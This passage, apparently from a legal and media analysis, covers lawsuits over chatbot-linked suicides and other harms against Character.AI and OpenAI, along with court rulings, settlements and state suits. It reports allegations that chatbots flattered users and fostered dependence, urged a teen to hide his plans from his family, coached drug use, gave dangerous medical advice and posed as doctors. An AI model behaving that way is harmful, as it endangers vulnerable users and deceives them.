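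FIRE is probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in the ordinary sense. Goldman calls the opposite view "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". But the worst consequences the brief describes would follow from a ruling that AI output is never speech, and Conway had not made that ruling.

It is harder to say whether the suit would have survived if Conway had accepted that the output was speech. FIRE thought such a finding might end the case. Garcia's side replied that the free speech questions might be important but answering them would do little to advance the litigation (Mealey's, 2025). Conway refused the appeal in July. She said the case would go forward even if the higher court reversed her, and that the higher court would have to examine the factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

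Her answer works only if courts can separate an app's design from what its chatbots say. Goldman thinks they can't, because nobody can discuss the alleged defects without discussing the content, and because design is expression. He also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. That last argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, though the Court's reasoning concerned sexual material and may not apply to a general chat app.

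### Character.AI's safety changes

Character.AI changed its app several times during the suits. In October 2024 it was showing some users a pop-up with a suicide prevention hotline. The pop-up had not existed when Setzer died. Tubefilter (2024) described a test by a New York Times reporter, who raised depression and self-harm on a new account and saw no pop-up.

In December, the month of the Texas suit, Character.AI announced a separate model for under-18s with tighter limits on sensitive content. It also announced a reminder that would appear after an hour of chatting. It planned to add parental controls in early 2025 that would show how long a child spent on the app and which characters they talked to most, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

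Despite these measures, Garcia found a chatbot based on her dead son on the platform in March 2025, and her lawyers found several more with a simple search. Fortune (2025) reported that three of them, which carried his name and picture, were no longer available.

The largest change came on 29 October 2025, when the company said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November. Fortune (2025) quoted it as wanting to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety". Garcia told NBC News that the policy came "too late", and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that other litigants and advocates doubted it would be enough.

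The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the company, but it was also under pressure from regulators and the press. The changes would not have proved Garcia's case, because US evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to show that a product was defective. The rules do this so that companies aren't afraid to make fixes.

### The January 2026 settlement

On 7 January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. Fortune (2026) described an agreement "in principle", with no details disclosed and no admission of liability in the filings.

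Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app caused Setzer's death or whether its design was defective. Google's responsibility for the model is also undecided. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* had warned that Conway's ruling might go unreviewed for years without an appeal, and the settlement removed the obvious route to one. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

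Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI that same month, and Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that posed as licensed doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing potential liabilities from litigation among its reasons.

### Ars Technica's headlines on Character.AI

Independent sources confirm very little of Ars Technica's coverage of these suits. One headline they do confirm, on a story about the Pennsylvania case (Brodkin, May 2026), begins *Character.AI sued over chatbot that claims to be a real doctor*. "Sued" makes clear that this is a legal dispute, but the headline states as fact that the chatbot claims to be a doctor. That is a fairly small fault, because the state quoted a chat in which the chatbot claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence, and it is much easier to check what a chatbot said than whether it caused a death.

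The evidence for a headline on Garcia's suit is weaker because it comes from a reader's collection of bookmarks. *Test Information Space* lists an Ars Technica story as *Chatbot that lawsuit says caused teen's suicide is now more dangerous for kids*, without an author or date. That wording attributes the cause of death to the lawsuit, but the claim that the chatbot is now more dangerous reads as Ars Technica's own finding. Popular Science avoided this problem by putting "lawsuit claims" at the end of its headline, where it applies to the whole sentence. The published Ars Technica headline may have differed from the bookmark, so this criticism is tentative.

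Other writers on the case do not seem to have relied on Ars Technica. Goldman, JURIST and the ABA Journal do not credit it, and Tech Justice Law lists six press reports, all from other outlets, including The New York Times, the BBC and The Guardian.

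## The Raine suit and the cases that followed against OpenAI, from August 2025

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025, three months after Conway let Garcia's suit proceed. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. He began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was telling it about his anxiety and his thoughts of suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines found Adam's chats on his phone and could quote them at length, whereas Garcia couldn't read some of her son's last messages.

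### What the Raines alleged

Edelson PC's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), contains seven claims. Two are for product liability and two for negligence, with one of each pair over defective design and the other over failure to warn. The other three are for wrongful death, violation of California's unfair competition law, and a survival action, which lets an estate bring the claims the dead person could have brought. The defendants include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

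The design claims concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It stored personal details from earlier chats, wrote as if it felt empathy, and tended to flatter and agree with users. The Raines allege that OpenAI chose these features to make people dependent on ChatGPT. They also allege that OpenAI gave the model conflicting instructions, telling it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended.

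OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event. The Raines say that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, and that this squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. Their best evidence about the tests is a set of figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o handled every request for self-harm instructions correctly when tested with single prompts, but its success rate was 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The Raines conclude that the company "actively concealed" the danger. The figures don't prove that, because OpenAI may not have run the longer tests before the launch, but failing to run them would help the negligence claims.

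The Raines also accuse OpenAI of ignoring its own warnings. Their lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which estimates how likely a message is to involve self-harm, flagged 377 messages, and that the rate rose to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

These numbers are less conclusive than they look. Only 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50%, and 23 above 90%. The lawyers had the scores before discovery, so they may have got them by running the chats through OpenAI's public moderation tool. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its staff or systems noticed at the time. The count of 1,275 also includes any replies that urged Adam to get help, along with the harmful ones.

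The Raines argue that a safer design was possible by pointing out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, citing a hearing in the New York copyright litigation. The comparison is fair for direct questions about suicide methods, which are about as easy to recognise as a request for a whole book. It is less fair for a teenager's remarks about despair, which may be ambiguous. Cutting off a suicidal user could also do harm.

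The Raines originally alleged that OpenAI could have ended conversations about suicide automatically but chose not to. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI once had such a safeguard and removed it before launching GPT-4o. If internal documents support this, OpenAI will find it much harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

The family wants damages and a court order requiring age verification and parental controls. They also want OpenAI to delete models built from conversations it obtained from minors without proper safeguards, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025).

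### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI expressed sympathy and published a blog post about its safeguards on the day of the suit. The company conceded that the safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is consistent with the 73.5% figure, and said it would make emergency services easier to reach. In September it announced parental controls.

That month OpenAI also asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the past five years. Jay Edelson, one of the Raines' lawyers, called the requests "despicable". People who supervised Adam might know of other causes of his distress, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed footage of a memorial.

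OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. Its main argument was that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. If a jury agreed, the Raines would lose most of their case. But they allege that ChatGPT's defects were a "substantial factor" in the death, and a jury could accept that even if it thought other things had contributed.

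OpenAI supports its argument with Adam's own messages. He told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. He also said he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. These messages are evidence that he might have died even without ChatGPT, but they also mean he told OpenAI's product that he was at high risk. The Raines also quote a message in which ChatGPT urged him not to let his family see a sign of what he was planning, which makes it awkward for OpenAI to blame the people around him for not noticing.

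The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources, but they call this "perfunctory" and allege that it then kept answering his questions. Both accounts could be true. A jury would have to read what else ChatGPT wrote to him, especially in his last days, because it could learn little about that from the number of referrals.

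OpenAI's weakest argument is that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Under California law, a product has to be reasonably safe when people use it in foreseeable ways, not only in permitted ones, and OpenAI foresaw conversations about suicide because it had written instructions telling its model how to handle them. OpenAI has a better argument that Adam got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, since those reasons could have misled even a well-designed system. The Raines reply that ChatGPT had months of other messages showing what he meant.

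OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that plaintiffs increasingly try to avoid that defence by suing over design features, as the Raines do.

### Two Ars Technica headlines

Ars Technica reported the suit under the headline *'ChatGPT killed my son': Parents' lawsuit describes suicide notes in chat logs* (August 2025). This is fair as a legal headline because the quotation marks attribute the accusation to a parent and the word "lawsuit" identifies the source of the rest.

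The Ars headline does less well against guidelines on reporting suicide. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe methods, reduce a suicide to a single cause, report the details of a suicide note or write sensational headlines, because such coverage can lead vulnerable people to imitate the death. The headline doesn't mention a method, but it opens with a single cause and then draws attention to notes. A reporter can hardly avoid the question of cause when the lawsuit is about it, but the headline didn't need the most dramatic quotation available. Bloomberg Law's headline that day said only that the family of a teenager who died by suicide had sued, and its story ended with the number of the US crisis line, 988.

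The second headline, *OpenAI says dead teen violated TOS when he used ChatGPT to plan suicide* (Belanger, November 2025), accurately attributes the argument to OpenAI. But it gives only the weakest part of the company's defence, leaving out the denial of causation and the 100 referrals. Someone who read only this headline would think the defence rested entirely on OpenAI's terms of service. Bloomberg Law put the denial in its headline and the referrals in its first sentence.

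The Guardian also led with OpenAI's argument, under the headline *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since the argument was the most surprising thing in the filing and readers may want to know that a company would make it. But the Guardian's "misuse" covers more of OpenAI's case than Ars's "violated TOS" does, and Ars's "dead teen" is needlessly harsh. Neither headline suggests that Condé Nast's deal with OpenAI made Ars Technica softer on the company.

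The New York Times had its own conflict of interest, because it had been suing OpenAI over copyright for 20 months when it reported the Raine suit. According to Hendrix, the Times and NBC News were the first to report it. A story that damaged OpenAI's reputation might have suited the Times, though it would hardly have affected the copyright case. Readers also didn't have to rely on the Times, because NBC covered the suit too and anyone could read the complaint.

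### More deaths and other injuries

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits in California, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of them had died by suicide. The other three alleged psychological harm and can testify about their own experiences with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the claims included negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The last two are crimes, but these were civil suits, so nobody faced prison.

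The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, had killed her and then himself in August. Adams was not using ChatGPT herself, so OpenAI can't argue that she broke its terms of use or ignored its warnings.

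The estate also said OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history of Soelberg's chats. The Raines had not faced this problem because they had their son's phone. A company may have good reasons to protect a dead user's privacy, but OpenAI was also withholding what could be the best evidence against it. The missing chats might show ChatGPT encouraging violence, which would help the estate, or repeatedly telling Soelberg to see a doctor, which would help OpenAI.

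Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal suit on 29 December, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt it in favour of the state case over the death of Soelberg's mother, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in dispute, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Both courts may therefore end up assessing Soelberg's chats.

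Other suits allege that ChatGPT gave bad advice. In May 2026 the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, accused ChatGPT of acting as a "drug coach", according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). A Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, saying ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

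The advice cases may be easier to prove than the suicide cases. A doctor can say whether a medication schedule was dangerous and whether following it could have led to a death, whereas the reasons for a suicide are usually harder to separate. The plaintiffs still have to show that the person relied on ChatGPT's advice.

One of the October 2026 suits tests whether OpenAI's changes have worked. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine and months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. The family alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI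 Over Deaths* reports that, by his father's count, "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions. The count is strange, though a teenager who had been reading about philosophy might well use those words often. His father told the Focal that the family had never worried about ChatGPT, and parents who see no danger are unlikely to turn on controls.

### The states' suits

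Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits, each in its own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight suits. Texas also sued that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

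The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence, and the flattery and imitation of emotion that the Raines also complained about. They also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These are consumer protection cases, which a state can generally win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The states therefore avoid the hardest part of the families' cases, but their own cases depend much more on the wording of OpenAI's safety claims.

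*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states borrowed this approach from litigation against Meta that won $942 million. It also notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Being safer than competitors may help OpenAI's reputation, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that the company misled people about its own product.

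### Would liability mean more monitoring?

Techdirt has objected that holding AI companies liable for what users do will push them to monitor those users. The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are good evidence for this. According to Michigan Public, victims and their families allege in seven suits that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not telling the authorities. If they win, AI companies will have a strong reason to report more people to the police, including many who would never have hurt anyone.

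Liability could also lead some companies to monitor fewer chats, if courts punish them only for ignoring dangers they had already noticed. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that looks at fewer chats can make that argument more easily.

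Techdirt's objection is less convincing against the Raines' main claims. OpenAI could make its model flatter users less, or always refuse questions about suicide methods, without an employee reading anyone's chats. The objection applies more strongly to the claim that OpenAI should have acted on flagged messages, and to parental controls and age checks, which require the company to learn more about its users.

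### Where the Raine case stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI in California's state courts, so that one judge could manage them together (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and had also asked for a stay. The Raines opposed coordination, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Adams's estate. Murphy put all 12 cases on hold until a trial judge took over. The Raines had filed first, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting for the others.

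At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers told that judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August he appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and warned them to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December he had 33 cases. Swift expected the litigation to last for years, and it is not clear when a jury will hear the Raines' claims.

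Before then, Schulman may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings, and National Law Review reports that courts have disagreed on whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product. A federal judge in California ruled the same year that courts should look at each feature separately, which is close to Conway's approach to Character.AI. If Schulman sides with OpenAI, the Raines would lose their product liability claims and perhaps part of their negligence case. If he considers each feature separately, they could still argue that GPT-4o's memory or its missing safeguards made it defective.
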